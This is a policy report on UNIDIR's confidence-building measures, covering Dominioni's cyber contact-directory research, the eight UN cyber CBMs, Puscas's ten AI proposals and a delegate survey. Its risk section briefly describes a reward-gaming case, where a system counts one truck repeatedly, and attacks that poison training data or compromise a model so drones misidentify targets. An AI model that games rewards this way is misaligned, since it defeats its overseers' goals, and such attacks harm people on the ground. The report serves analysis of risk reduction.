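# Samuele Dominioni's work on confidence-building measures and UNIDIR's proposals for military AI

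## What confidence-building measures are, and who wrote what at UNIDIR

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps states take to lower the risk of misreading one another. Examples include a direct line between two capitals, advance notice of a military exercise, and a list of officials to contact after a cyberattack. Most have no legal force. Modern CBMs date from the Cold War, when governments wanted to keep an accident or false alarm from starting a war. States have since extended them to cyberspace and other fields, and some now want them for artificial intelligence (AI).

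The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva has published on both of these newer fields. Samuele Dominioni, a senior researcher there, studies CBMs for cyberspace. His colleague Ioana Puscas wrote the institute's reports on CBMs for AI. They work in the same programme and use much the same vocabulary, so readers can easily credit one with the other's ideas.

### Definition and origins

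The UN's disarmament office describes confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) uses this as the standard definition. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) gives a narrower one for information and communications technology (ICT), the term UN diplomats prefer to "cyber". It defines CBMs as sets of measures that states agree on to reduce misunderstandings, misperceptions and other sources of tension in their use of ICT.

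Dominioni describes CBMs as "agreed", while Puscas accepts that a state can pursue one alone. By Puscas's account, a government that simply published its rules for military AI could count as having taken a CBM, but Dominioni's wording would also require some agreement with other states. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Puscas also holds that the measures produce trust only if states develop and apply the underlying procedures together.

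The best-known early case is the hotline of 1963, which let the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union communicate directly during a military crisis. It was a telegraph link with one wire circuit and one radio circuit, and it was used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which restricted military activities in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observation, all on a voluntary basis.

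Suppose an army gathers a large force near a border for an autumn exercise. To a cautious neighbour, this looks much like preparation for an attack, so it may call up its reserves. The first army then sees those reserves moving towards it and may suspect an attack in turn. The Helsinki measures prevent this misreading by giving the neighbour advance notice of roughly where and when the exercise will take place, and on what scale. The neighbour can compare the notice with what its own scouts and satellites pick up. If the two match, it has less reason to mobilise. If the force is much bigger than announced, or stays in the field after the exercise should have ended, the neighbour can treat the mismatch as a warning.

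A government planning an attack could also send a reassuring notice, so notification helps most between governments that do not want a war and are afraid of starting one by accident. Later agreements partly addressed the problem of false notices. The Stockholm Document of 1986 included CBMs that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 covered immediate steps to reduce risk and longer-term routines, such as on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information.

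How well these measures worked is hard to establish. Leaders' use of the hotline in two wars is evidence that they found it worth having, but doesn't show that it stopped either crisis from spreading. Puscas acknowledges that CBMs have not always succeeded, but thinks they can be highly effective where states share an interest in them and have a workable way to carry them out. She also notes that in a peace process, CBMs may help negotiations progress without addressing the causes of the conflict.

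### How CBMs differ from treaties and norms

An arms control treaty is legally binding. It typically limits or bans certain weapons, and it often includes a way to check that the parties comply. A CBM usually leaves arsenals as they are and changes what states know about each other or how they behave when their forces meet. A state that ignores a voluntary CBM mostly damages its own credibility.

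The distinction between CBMs and treaties is not always clear. The Incidents at Sea agreement was formal and signed, and it restricted what navies could do. The Vienna Document provides for the kind of inspections that many people associate with treaties. Both still belong to the history of CBMs because their purpose was to prevent surprise and miscalculation, and neither required anyone to give up weapons.

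Diplomats argue about this boundary because some suspect that CBMs will be used to delay a treaty. The dispute is plain in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and formally included CBMs in its timetable in March 2023. As Puscas recounts, the Non-Aligned Movement and a separate group of states seeking a new protocol have stressed that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan has argued that such measures are meaningful against a background of binding rules. Türkiye, by contrast, wanted the group to prioritize CBMs as part of a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom said that a binding instrument could not adequately replace CBMs, and that states would need CBMs to implement one even if they agreed on it.

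Puscas observes that what states say about CBMs tends to follow their positions on a treaty. Broad support for CBMs is therefore weak evidence that states agree on their purpose. Some governments want CBMs to supplement law, while others would be content with CBMs alone.

A norm is a standard of conduct. The Cyber Policy Portal, UNIDIR's database of national cyber policies, lists voluntary norms and CBMs as separate elements of the UN framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, alongside international law and capacity-building (help for states that lack the staff or skills to take part). A UN expert group drew up 11 such norms in 2015. They express what the international community expects of states and do not replace or alter states' legal obligations.

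Norms and cyber CBMs are both voluntary, but norms set standards for judging conduct, while CBMs help governments find out what is happening before they judge. Under one of the 11 norms, for example, a state should not use ICT to damage another state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. Under a CBM, states exchange information about how they protect that infrastructure, or name an official who will answer when something goes wrong. Some subjects could be covered by either. Several states wanted the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities to become a global CBM, but according to Dominioni it ended up in the guidance on carrying out a norm.

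### Capabilities and behaviour

CBMs also differ in whether they concern a state's capabilities (its forces, its equipment and the performance of its weapons) or its behaviour, meaning what it does with them. The annual exchange of military information under the Vienna Document deals largely with capabilities. Notice of an exercise and rules for how warships operate near one another deal with behaviour.

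A measure of either type can consist of sharing information or accepting a limit. States can tell each other how many tanks they have or cap the number, though a cap is close to classic arms control. They can announce a manoeuvre or agree not to hold one in a particular place. The hotline requires no advance disclosure, but it lets each side ask the other about behaviour that looks alarming.

The distinction matters for cyberspace because a cyber capability is hard to declare. Unlike a tank, an unknown flaw in a rival's software loses its value once it is declared, because the rival can then repair it. Inspectors also have nothing comparable to a row of vehicles to count. This may help explain why, as Dominioni records, a proposal by a few states for transparency about cyber capabilities won no further support in the UN talks of 2021 to 2025. States instead accepted the voluntary sharing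 of strategies, policies, legislation and the like, in wording that avoided anything more demanding.

Dominioni does not say why the proposal failed, and secrecy is only one possible reason. But the failure fits the general pattern of cyber CBMs, which mostly help governments talk to each other and explain their policies, and reveal little about what those governments could do in an attack.

### Dominioni's post and publications

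Dominioni is a senior researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. His UNIDIR profile gives his particular expertise as cyber diplomacy, cyber capacity-building and CBMs in cyberspace, and does not mention AI. His job includes supporting UN negotiations, states and regional organisations with research, briefings and workshops. Before joining UNIDIR, he was a research fellow at the cybersecurity centre of ISPI, an Italian foreign policy institute, and a consultant on projects supported by bodies such as the Council of Europe and the European Commission. He has a doctorate in political history and international relations from Sciences Po in Paris and the IMT School in Lucca.

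In 2023 Dominioni published a study of directories of points of contact, the offices or officials that states name to receive and answer messages from other states on a given subject. In 2024 he and Giacomo Persi Paoli, a UNIDIR colleague, wrote a short illustrated paper on AI and ICT security. UNIDIR summarises it as an outline of how AI can serve attackers and defenders of computer networks. The paper is the closest his established work comes to military AI, but its subject is AI in cyber operations, a small part of how armed forces use the technology.

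The third work is a book-length study of the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN group open to all member states that negotiated on ICT security from 2021 to 2025. UNIDIR published it on 24 June 2026, with Dominioni and Persi Paoli as editors. Dominioni wrote the chapter on CBMs, which traces how states turned a general approval of such measures into a working directory of contacts. Other authors wrote other chapters, including Andraz Kastelic, who covers the norms in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). A claim about norms attributed to "Dominioni's 2026 book" is therefore probably Kastelic's. Dominioni has also written an entry on CBMs in cyberspace for an Elgar encyclopedia of cyberspace and international law, which his 2026 chapter lists as forthcoming.

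### The reports on AI

Ioana Puscas alone wrote UNIDIR's three reports on CBMs for AI. Her framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022), set out two phases of work, first mapping the risks and then searching for measures that might reduce them. *AI and International Security* (Puscas 2023) completed the first phase by surveying the main categories of risk. Her 2024 report, which has the same main title as the framing paper, completed the second. It lists possible measures and a group of states' reactions to them.

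Dominioni is not known to have proposed a framework of confidence-building measures for military AI. UNIDIR's 2025 policy paper on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security*, has six authors, including Persi Paoli, Afina and Puscas, but not Dominioni.

On 18 September 2026 UNIDIR released *From Cyberspace to AI*, a paper on what future discussions of military AI could learn from ICT security. The subject combines Dominioni's field with Puscas's, so he would be a natural author, but his authorship is unconfirmed. The only name in the web page's metadata is Maria Belen Lopez Conte, which also appears on many unrelated UNIDIR pages and probably belongs to the site's editor. The paper's subtitle refers to translating norms, with confidence building as one topic among several, so even if Dominioni did write it, it would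 not clearly be a framework of CBMs.

Puscas's list covers AI in international peace and security broadly, not just its military uses. She offers it as tentative ideas to start a conversation, and adds that it does not necessarily reflect a UNIDIR position. The institute's reports routinely carry a notice that the views in them are the author's own. Calling the list a UNIDIR framework for military AI would therefore also be slightly imprecise.

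### Status and funding

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations and relies on voluntary contributions. The acknowledgements in Puscas's 2024 report list the funders of its work on AI as the governments of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Microsoft. In a report on due diligence in cyberspace, UNIDIR (2023) named Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft as funders of the Security and Technology Programme. That acknowledgement covers the programme in which Dominioni works, not any particular study of his.

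Microsoft is the only company on either list. It sells software and AI services to governments, and one of the eight cyber CBMs states have agreed at the UN calls for stronger partnerships with the private sector. The funding is relevant when either author discusses the role of companies, though it is not evidence of influence.

UNIDIR, Dominioni's employer, helped to organise the first simulation exercise for the UN's directory of cyber contacts in March 2025, and the agreed text on information-sharing refers to the institute's Cyber Policy Portal. He therefore has inside knowledge of the process, but when he judges how well it has gone, he is partly judging his employer's work.

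## Dominioni's research on contact points between states in cyberspace

Much of Dominioni's research on cyber CBMs concerns the directory of points of contact. *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023) explains why governments might need one. Malicious activity in cyberspace often crosses borders, takes place in an opaque environment and is hard to attribute. A government that misreads an incident may respond in a way that escalates quickly.

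Suppose a country's hospitals lose access to their patient records, and its technicians trace the traffic to servers in a neighbouring state. The neighbour's intelligence service might be responsible, but so might a criminal gang, or someone in a third country who hijacked the servers to frame the neighbour. If the government knows which office to call there, it can pass on the technical details and ask for help. The neighbour can then check its networks, take the servers offline or explain what it has found.

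A guilty government can offer false reassurance here too, but a call gives an innocent one the chance to act before anyone accuses it. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript from 23 July 2026, has the delegate of Côte d'Ivoire warning that without reliable channels a technical incident can become a political crisis. (The Global Mechanism is the permanent UN body on ICT security that took over from the OEWG in 2026.)

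### The 2023 study

International bodies had kept lists of contacts for years, but Dominioni knew of no study of how the lists worked. He wrote one for the diplomats in the OEWG, who had agreed to set up a global directory and were still discussing its design.

He began by comparing ten existing directories. Three dealt with cybersecurity between states, three with cybercrime and four with arms agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Between March and June 2022 he held ten interviews with experts and practitioners involved in the directories. He then sent a 20-question survey to all UN member states, and 47 people from 41 states replied by March 2023. He counted one answer per state.

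Dominioni sorts directories by the direction information flows. In a vertical directory, contacts mainly report to a secretariat, the office that runs the directory, for example on how their state is carrying out a treaty. In a horizontal directory, contacts deal with one another and may have to answer requests for help at any hour. In a mixed directory, they do both. The horizontal function matters most in a cyber crisis, when an official whose main task is to file an annual report may be the wrong person to call.

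All ten directories supported communication. Six also supported technical, operational or legal assistance between states, five supported reporting, and five supported coordination between domestic agencies. Only the directory for the UN programme on small arms was open to the public. Half listed only technical contacts, such as a computer emergency response team or a police cybercrime unit. On average, each secretariat had two people maintaining the directory, usually alongside other duties.

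In the survey, 39 of the 41 states considered a global directory important, and 21 of those called it essential. Thirty-one wanted it to include both diplomatic and technical contacts. Most wanted nomination to remain voluntary. Thirty thought the secretariat should run exercises or communication checks, but only 18 wanted it to do capacity-building.

These figures probably overstate support for the idea among all governments. The respondents made up about a fifth of the UN's membership, and states that cared about the subject had more reason to reply. Sixteen belonged to the UN's Western European and Others group and only three were African. Russia took part, but the United States and China did not. Dominioni later named the United States and China among the states that had voiced early doubts about the directory in the UN talks.

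### Why contacts fail to answer

Interviewees complained most often about outdated contact details. If an official changes jobs and nobody tells the secretariat, urgent messages can go to an abandoned mailbox. Dominioni recommends scheduled reminders, preferably sent to an address other than the contact's own in case the contact has left. He also advises states to name an office instead of a person, because people fall ill, take holidays and change jobs.

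Some states never name a contact, either because they lack staff and technical skills or because the subject is a low priority at home. He suggests offering them training, practical help and events that explain what the directory is for.

Contacts may also fail to respond even when their details are up to date. A few secretariats check for this with ping tests, sending a short message and measuring how long the contact takes to reply. Interviewees thought these tests helped to keep contacts alert. A reply shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but not that this person can find out what happened or has the authority to tell a foreign government. Dominioni found that some states gave the role to a junior employee or a low-ranking agency, and that knowledge was lost when the holder left without a handover. He recommends spelling out the contact's functions in the founding document and having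 the secretariat offer guidance and training.

States may hesitate to put their contact details on an online platform that hackers could attack, so Dominioni recommends agreed information-security standards and a protected section of an existing official website. An update from an unknown email address could also redirect a country's messages to a stranger. The secretariat should check such changes with the foreign ministry or another competent authority.

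This advice is sensible and comes from people who run directories, but it has not been tested. Dominioni states that he did not assess how effective the ten directories were. He also found that secretariats often had no data on whether members used their directory, so they could not have told him which practices improved it. He recommends finding out how often states use a directory and for what purposes. This may be awkward, since two governments in a dispute might not want a third party to know they are talking.

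### The UN directory

In 2013, a UN expert group suggested exchanging national contacts, and in 2015 another proposed a directory. The OEWG agreed in August 2022 to create one. Governments then put forward competing designs. Oleg Shakirov, who attended the talks for a Russian think tank, described them in PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (2023).

Russia proposed separate diplomatic and technical contacts. A request would go to the technical contact only if there were no tensions between the two states, and otherwise diplomats would handle it. A group of twelve states, including Australia, Brazil, Germany and Singapore, wanted to build on regional directories, run regular communication checks, and have contacts work together outside crises, for example in exercises. Russia saw no need for extra money, while the group expected the UN's Office for Disarmament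 Affairs (UNODA) to need more. Shakirov thought the differences could be bridged, and states agreed on the main elements in 2023.

UNODA invited nominations on 8 January 2024 and launched the directory on 9 May. By then, 92 states had named a contact, and the contacts held their first meeting on the day of the launch. In June UNODA sent the first ping, an email asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. That is a long time in a fast-moving attack, so the test mainly checked that the addresses worked. In March 2025, UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, ran a more demanding test, the first simulation exercise. According to a United Nations transcript of 22 July 2026, Canada supported holding a second exercise that autumn.

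The directory had more than 120 member states by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), the notice for an event that Russia funded. In July 2026 the Russian delegate put the total at 125, or about two thirds of UN members. Growth has therefore slowed considerably since the first year and a half. Some of the states that have not joined are very small. Nauru said in July that it was committed to joining, and that the same few officials often handle its cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy.

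In 2023, PIR Center published Shakirov's doubts about what would happen between states that distrust each other. Shakirov asked whether the state receiving a request could dispute the facts, or ignore the message because the arrangement was voluntary. States described both sides of this problem at the July 2026 session. Russia complained of "dead contacts", of listed organisations with no authority to cooperate, and of governments that ignored its requests for political reasons. According to the United Nations transcript, Germany said its cybersecurity agency had answered messages from an unnamed state and recommended involving a second authority, but that state kept sending identical requests without taking the replies into account.

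An unanswered message may mean that nobody is there to receive it, that the state has refused to reply for political reasons, or that an overworked official has seen the same request before. Better contact details would help only in the first case. Pacific island states asked others to use the network of contact points proportionately, and Kiribati pointed out that every message takes time from the small team that also defends the country's computer networks.

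The directory cannot resolve a deeper disagreement between Russia and the United Kingdom over whether a private inquiry should come before a public accusation. Russia presents the directory as an alternative to publicly blaming other states for attacks without proof. The United Kingdom told the session that using it may be inappropriate when an attack is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign, and that the directory does not change a state's right to attribute attacks.

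### The eight global measures

The directory is first on a list of eight voluntary global CBMs. States adopted four in 2023 and four more in 2024. The table sorts them by main function, though some serve more than one.

| No. | What states agreed to do | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name contacts for the global directory and use it | Cooperation |
| 2 | Continue dialogue and consultations at every level | Cooperation |
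| 3 | Share national strategies, policies, laws and good practice | Transparency |
| 4 | Encourage the joint development and exercise of CBMs | Cooperation |
| 5 | Exchange information on partnerships that strengthen ICT security capacity | Cooperation |
| 6 | Hold regular seminars, workshops and training | Cooperation |
| 7 | Exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure | Transparency |
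| 8 | Strengthen partnerships with the private sector | Cooperation |

None limits what a state may do in cyberspace, which helps to explain why rivals could agree on them.

### What states accepted and what they refused

In his 2026 chapter, Dominioni draws lessons from how the list came about. One is to start with what is feasible. The OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, raised points of contact in two of the five questions he sent to states before the first session. The UN had already discussed the idea for several years. Some governments still worried about the UN's capacity, the budget, overlap with regional networks and their own sovereignty, and it took a step-by-step approach to persuade them. Feasibility is easier to recognise afterwards than at the start, which limits how useful this advice is to a future chair.

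He also recommends basing the talks on one agreed measure before expanding them. Exercises are his best example. Singapore, Malaysia, Costa Rica and others proposed simulations or ping tests in the early sessions, but most states did not take them up. After states had agreed on the directory, the proposals returned as ways to make it work and gained much wider support. The OEWG's final report in 2025 mandated regular simulations and ping tests. Similarly, some states explored a separate CBM on technical cooperation between national computer emergency response teams, but the teams appear in the agreed texts mainly in connection with the directory.

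The anchoring explanation is plausible, though timing may account for part of the change. It is hard to support testing a directory that does not yet exist, and once it exists, someone has to check whether it works. Evidence from one negotiation is not enough to separate the two explanations.

Dominioni also wants negotiators to leave room for exploratory ideas, because proposals can take years to mature. The directory launched eleven years after it was first mentioned. He notes that states seldom attacked one another's proposals directly and more often set them aside for later. A shared glossary of technical terms is one idea still being proposed. Opponents thought it would take too long and fail, and the agreed text only invites states to share their own views on terminology. Iran revived the proposal in July 2026, asking the Global Mechanism to compile terms from the agreed reports and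 then work towards common meanings.

In Dominioni's account, states disliked measures they considered intrusive, including the proposed transparency about cyber capabilities, a council to attribute attacks and compulsory templates for messages between contacts. A voluntary template met less resistance, and UNODA circulated an example in March 2025, but states have not agreed on a standard version. Russia wants to finalise one and include precise data for technical contacts. Singapore would rather states use the directory flexibly before developing more templates and procedures.

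States were also wary of a long list of CBMs. China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore, a politically mixed group, backed the proposed CBM on reporting software vulnerabilities. It appeared in the 2023 progress report as a proposal with varying levels of support, but not in the later texts on CBMs. Several delegations, including France, South Korea and South Africa, urged that the final session focus on the eight agreed measures, and some delegations warned that a longer list of unimplemented measures could weaken the rest.

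Delegations seem to have objected to the substance of some proposals as well as to the growing length of the list. Iran and Russia supported a measure on supply chains and market access, but several delegations, including the United States and the United Kingdom, criticised such proposals and asked for their deletion.

### Whether states carry out the measures

Dominioni's lessons are mostly about reaching agreement. Helene Pleil, a researcher at the think tank interface, studied what happens afterwards. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, published by interface, compares the UN with five regional organisations in Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia that have adopted such measures. Pleil found that the measures are easier to formulate than to implement. Negotiators concentrated on wording that everyone could accept and left the practical details for later.

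This finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on feasibility, because states may agree to a measure only because it demands little. But Pleil's work also supports choosing a directory as the anchor, because measures that call for a concrete output, such as naming a contact, are the easiest to monitor. Regional secretariats often publish progress on these measures, while information on others is harder to find or not public.

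Part of the difficulty is that states can implement a CBM without meaning to. Pleil calls this implicit implementation, as when a government writes a cyber strategy for its own purposes and in doing so serves the aims of a CBM. In July 2026, South Africa's delegate described the eight global measures as "simple steps that member states take every day", to a greater or lesser degree. If that is right, a high rate of implementation would not show that the list had changed anyone's behaviour. Pleil argues that success should not be judged by outputs alone, since the dialogue itself builds trust. This is reasonable, but it makes a claim of success hard to disprove.

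The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has the longest regional record. It has 16 cyber CBMs, and its members discuss their progress in a working group that meets four times a year. The OSCE told the July session that 26 of its states had between them "adopted" nine of the measures, meaning they champion those measures and help other states carry them out. The other seven have no sponsor, although states may still be applying them.

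The gap in usage data that Dominioni found in 2023 has not closed for the UN directory. The Dominican Republic asked for response figures from the ping tests to be shared, and Russia wanted states to be told the results. Argentina's delegate said the directory's success depends less on periodic tests than on whether states trust it enough to use it when needed. South Africa encouraged governments to share success stories about help they had received through the directory.

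According to the United Nations transcript, the cases that delegates did describe at the session involved other channels. The Dominican Republic's delegate recalled a ransomware crisis in Latin America in which direct technical cooperation between states was decisive. The delegate said regional CBMs had helped create the trust needed to accept assistance, but were tools of prevention and not necessarily suited to handling an incident in real time. Tonga's delegate said that after a 2025 attack on its health system, established relationships with partners brought rapid help and eventually a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. The delegate called this an example of confidence-building that worked, and traced the trust behind it to years of cooperation among incident responders in the Pacific.

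## The measures UNIDIR proposed for AI, and what states said of them

Ioana Puscas started UNIDIR's project on CBMs for AI in December 2022. In the framing paper, she planned to concentrate on military applications because more work already existed on civilian ones. The scope later widened, and several of her 2024 proposals concern civilian research or national policy. UNIDIR returned to purely military uses in the policy paper by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025). Dominioni's known part in Puscas's project is small, and she thanks him in the 2023 risk report for advice during the research.

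### The risks behind the proposals

Puscas (2023) wanted governments to share an understanding of what could go wrong before they discussed remedies. She interviewed seven experts and reviewed technical and policy research, then grouped the risks in *AI Risks Taxonomy* into two clusters of three. One covers weaknesses in the technology and in how people use it, and the other covers the technology's effects on global security.

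Safety risks are unintended failures. Some models are brittle, meaning that they work well in familiar conditions but break down in new ones. Software that recognises ships, for example, may miss one in bad weather. Other models follow their instructions in a way that defeats the purpose. In one of Puscas's examples, a system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects learns to circle a single truck and count it repeatedly.

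Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, or make subtle changes to what its sensors pick up. Puscas points out that such attacks often take less expertise than building the model. The attacker may not need access to the weapon, since breaking into the manufacturer's model can be enough to make a drone misidentify its targets.

Human–machine interaction risks arise when people trust a system too much or too little, even if the technology works. In the early 2000s, the US Army's Patriot air defence system fired on friendly forces. Puscas points to operators who overestimated the system and to poorly designed interfaces, and notes that the system had not failed in a technical sense.

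In the global security cluster, miscalculation means acting on a wrong reading of an adversary or a battlefield. Puscas worried in 2023 about intelligence agencies using language models to summarise reports, because the models could not follow an analyst's reasoning. Models have improved greatly since then, but the risk remains. According to Puscas, people may react late or wrongly to a failure, especially if the system has worked well for a long time.

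Escalation can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that its rival will see the act as crossing a line. Puscas gives two hypothetical examples of accidental escalation. In one, a surveillance drone's navigation software fails near a disputed border, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. In the other, an air defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors after eight seconds. Another state's early-warning system detects the interceptors, and that state may order a counterattack.

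Proliferation covers both the spread of AI itself, which is easy to copy and adapt, and the use of AI to develop weapons such as toxic chemicals or malicious code.

The two accidents are hypothetical. Puscas acknowledged that some of the worst cases had not happened and were partly speculative, but she thought existing technology gave enough reason for concern. The Patriot incidents were real but involved an older kind of automation.

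### Precedents from other fields

Puscas divides CBMs into actions to take, which increase transparency or cooperation, and actions to avoid, which she calls constraints. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states practise transparency by exchanging data on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks. OSCE members cooperate on ICT security by naming contact points. As a constraint, the Vienna Document of 1999 limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three years.

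Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if its wording sets an explicit limit. Otherwise almost any measure could qualify. A promise to announce troop movements, for example, implies a promise not to make unannounced ones. Constraints have been less common in global agreements than in bilateral and regional ones.

Puscas drew on an internal workshop of UNIDIR's specialists in cyber, space, nuclear and biological weapons for lessons from these fields. The specialists described reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention as sparse and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but the specialists saw unwillingness to report as the bigger and more persistent obstacle. Participation has improved since. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 national returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The 2024 total is still only about 60% of the 189 states that now belong to the convention.

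A report can also increase suspicion. A government may declare no major change while its biotech industry visibly advances, or submit wrong information because its agencies failed to coordinate. Other states cannot easily tell such a mistake from concealment. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues mention doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and add that they receive little analysis and that access to many is restricted. The forms also risk falling behind the science. This could be a worse problem for AI, because a question about a particular technique might soon be out of date.

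In space, governments struggled to balance openness with secrecy, and the process stalled. Companies with their own investments to protect began working out best practices, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs". In cyberspace, many technicians saw the diplomats' measures as a rebranding of existing standards. More encouragingly, Puscas found that voluntary practices can gain political force over time, and that states that abruptly abandoned long-standing ones, such as nuclear self-reporting, met stern reactions.

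Puscas reproduces a useful test that a UN expert group on space devised in 2013. The test is to state, for each measure, who should do what, when and why, and how others could confirm that they had done it.

### The ten suggestions

Puscas proposed ten measures, six of them in two versions. Three mainly involve transparency, five cooperation and two constraint, although she did not sort them by type herself or match them to particular risks. None is a directory of contacts like the one states built for cyberspace, although she mentioned a mechanism for reporting incidents as a possible early step.

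The least demanding transparency measure is for states without a national AI strategy to commit to writing one, and for others to share good practice. Published strategies can reassure other states that a government intends to use AI responsibly. But Puscas notes that they do not by themselves build trust between adversaries or explain how a government would handle an incident.

States could also voluntarily publish their best practices for testing and evaluating AI, and the lessons they have learned. This mainly addresses safety risks. Armed forces normally test a system during development and again once it has matured. According to Puscas, that sequence does not suit systems that keep learning, and experts have not agreed on best practice. For example, an air force might disclose that it tests its drones' navigation over unfamiliar terrain with satellite signals jammed, and that a drone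 turns back when it loses its position. It would not have to reveal what the drone can detect. A neighbouring state might then be more willing to treat a stray drone as an accident. The measure's main weakness is that outsiders could not check that anyone had run the tests.

A legal review is a government's check on whether a weapon complies with international law. States could publish the steps in their reviews of AI-enabled weapons and say which departments and experts take part, while protecting sensitive information. They could also pay to train reviewers, which would make this a cooperation measure as well. The main purpose would be to prevent unlawful use, though careful reviewers might also catch safety problems or unrealistic expectations of human operators. Other states would not learn from the published procedure what the reviewers concluded about any particular weapon.

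Of the cooperation measures, military-to-military dialogue bears most directly on miscalculation and escalation. Officers would meet at agreed intervals, perhaps once a year, to discuss doctrine, rules of engagement and scenarios that might escalate, then share the results within their own forces. Two neighbours could, for instance, discuss the stray drone case and explain what each would do before shooting at it. They would have to do this in advance, because the eight seconds in the air defence scenario leave no time to consult anyone. The talks could also cover AI outside weapons, such as software that helps commanders choose a course of action.

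In 2022 Puscas had described a more ambitious suggestion by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an agreement on autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. It would include rules of behaviour, information about deployments and channels for military consultation. The 2024 list includes parts of this idea, but not the whole agreement as a single measure.

Three other forms of cooperation are less specifically military:

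- National experts could develop common definitions and standards for AI safety, possibly in a new international forum.
- Governments could fund civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity, and promote "Track II" exchanges, meaning unofficial talks between scientists and academics.
- To limit proliferation and misuse, states could strengthen their domestic controls and raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies.

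The remaining cooperation measure is a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on CBMs for AI, which the General Assembly could establish. Its members would meet regularly to discuss chosen themes and work out measures, as the space group did before its 2013 report. The group would not reduce any particular risk directly, and governments would have to commit time and staff before knowing what it might achieve.

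The constraint measures would require more of states. Governments could identify the most dangerous uses of AI and agree to avoid or restrict them, for example in a joint declaration with political but not legal force. Using AI in decisions about nuclear weapons is an obvious candidate. In February 2023, a US declaration called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of these weapons. The word "informing" matters because if states promised only that a human would decide on a launch, they could still use AI for early warning, and a false alarm could push that human towards the wrong decision. Any such promise would be difficult to verify because a rival cannot see what software a command system runs.

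The other constraint is a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It could set "rules of the road", red lines for deployment and ways to avoid unintended escalation.

### The workshop of May 2024

UNIDIR discussed the list with delegates from selected states, drawn from all the UN's regional groups, at a closed workshop in late May 2024. Puscas summarises the discussion without naming speakers or countries, so readers cannot tell whether the leading military powers took part or which states disagreed.

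Participants discussed whether to begin regionally or at the UN. Some noted that cyber CBMs had worked well in regions and that some states were already leading AI initiatives outside the UN. Others feared that without global norms, malicious actors would move to countries with no restrictions. They also argued that small groups would develop local understandings that would be "impossible" to broaden later. The cyber record gives some reason to doubt that last argument, since the OSCE agreed its first cyber measures in 2013 and states still adopted a global list ten years later. Participants generally saw regional and global work as complementary.

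Someone objected that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology, and that this could hinder work on CBMs. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. This reply is persuasive for measures that concern visible events. States can give notice of a rocket launch without defining a weapon, and two armies can discuss a stray drone without agreeing on whether its software counts as AI. The reply is less persuasive for limits on AI or legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, because governments need to know which systems those measures cover.

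Several participants called for capacity-building to narrow the gap between the states leading in AI and the rest. They wanted the process to include countries that are not developing the technology, and to offer more help than earlier processes had. Training would also prepare states to carry out the measures, some of which might eventually become binding law.

Participants also noted that AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and worried that talks on CBMs would overemphasise its dangers. AI can support economic development, and in war it may improve commanders' awareness of the battlefield and perhaps help them protect civilians. Participants still wanted to discuss security, but with a focus on specific risks. Some thought industry should take part as well.

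### The survey

At the workshop, delegates scored each option for acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and for impact, meaning the expected positive effect. Both scales ran from 1 to 4 (1 = none, 2 = low, 3 = moderate, 4 = high). The table gives the average scores.

| Type | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Commit to writing national AI strategies | 3.7 | 3.3 |
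| Transparency | Share best practices on strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Transparency | Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Transparency | Fund or train legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Transparency | Share testing and evaluation practices | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation | Expert exchanges on AI safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Cooperation | New international mechanisms on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
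| Cooperation | Military dialogue on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperation | Military dialogue on uses outside weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Cooperation | Support civilian AI safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Cooperation | Track II exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
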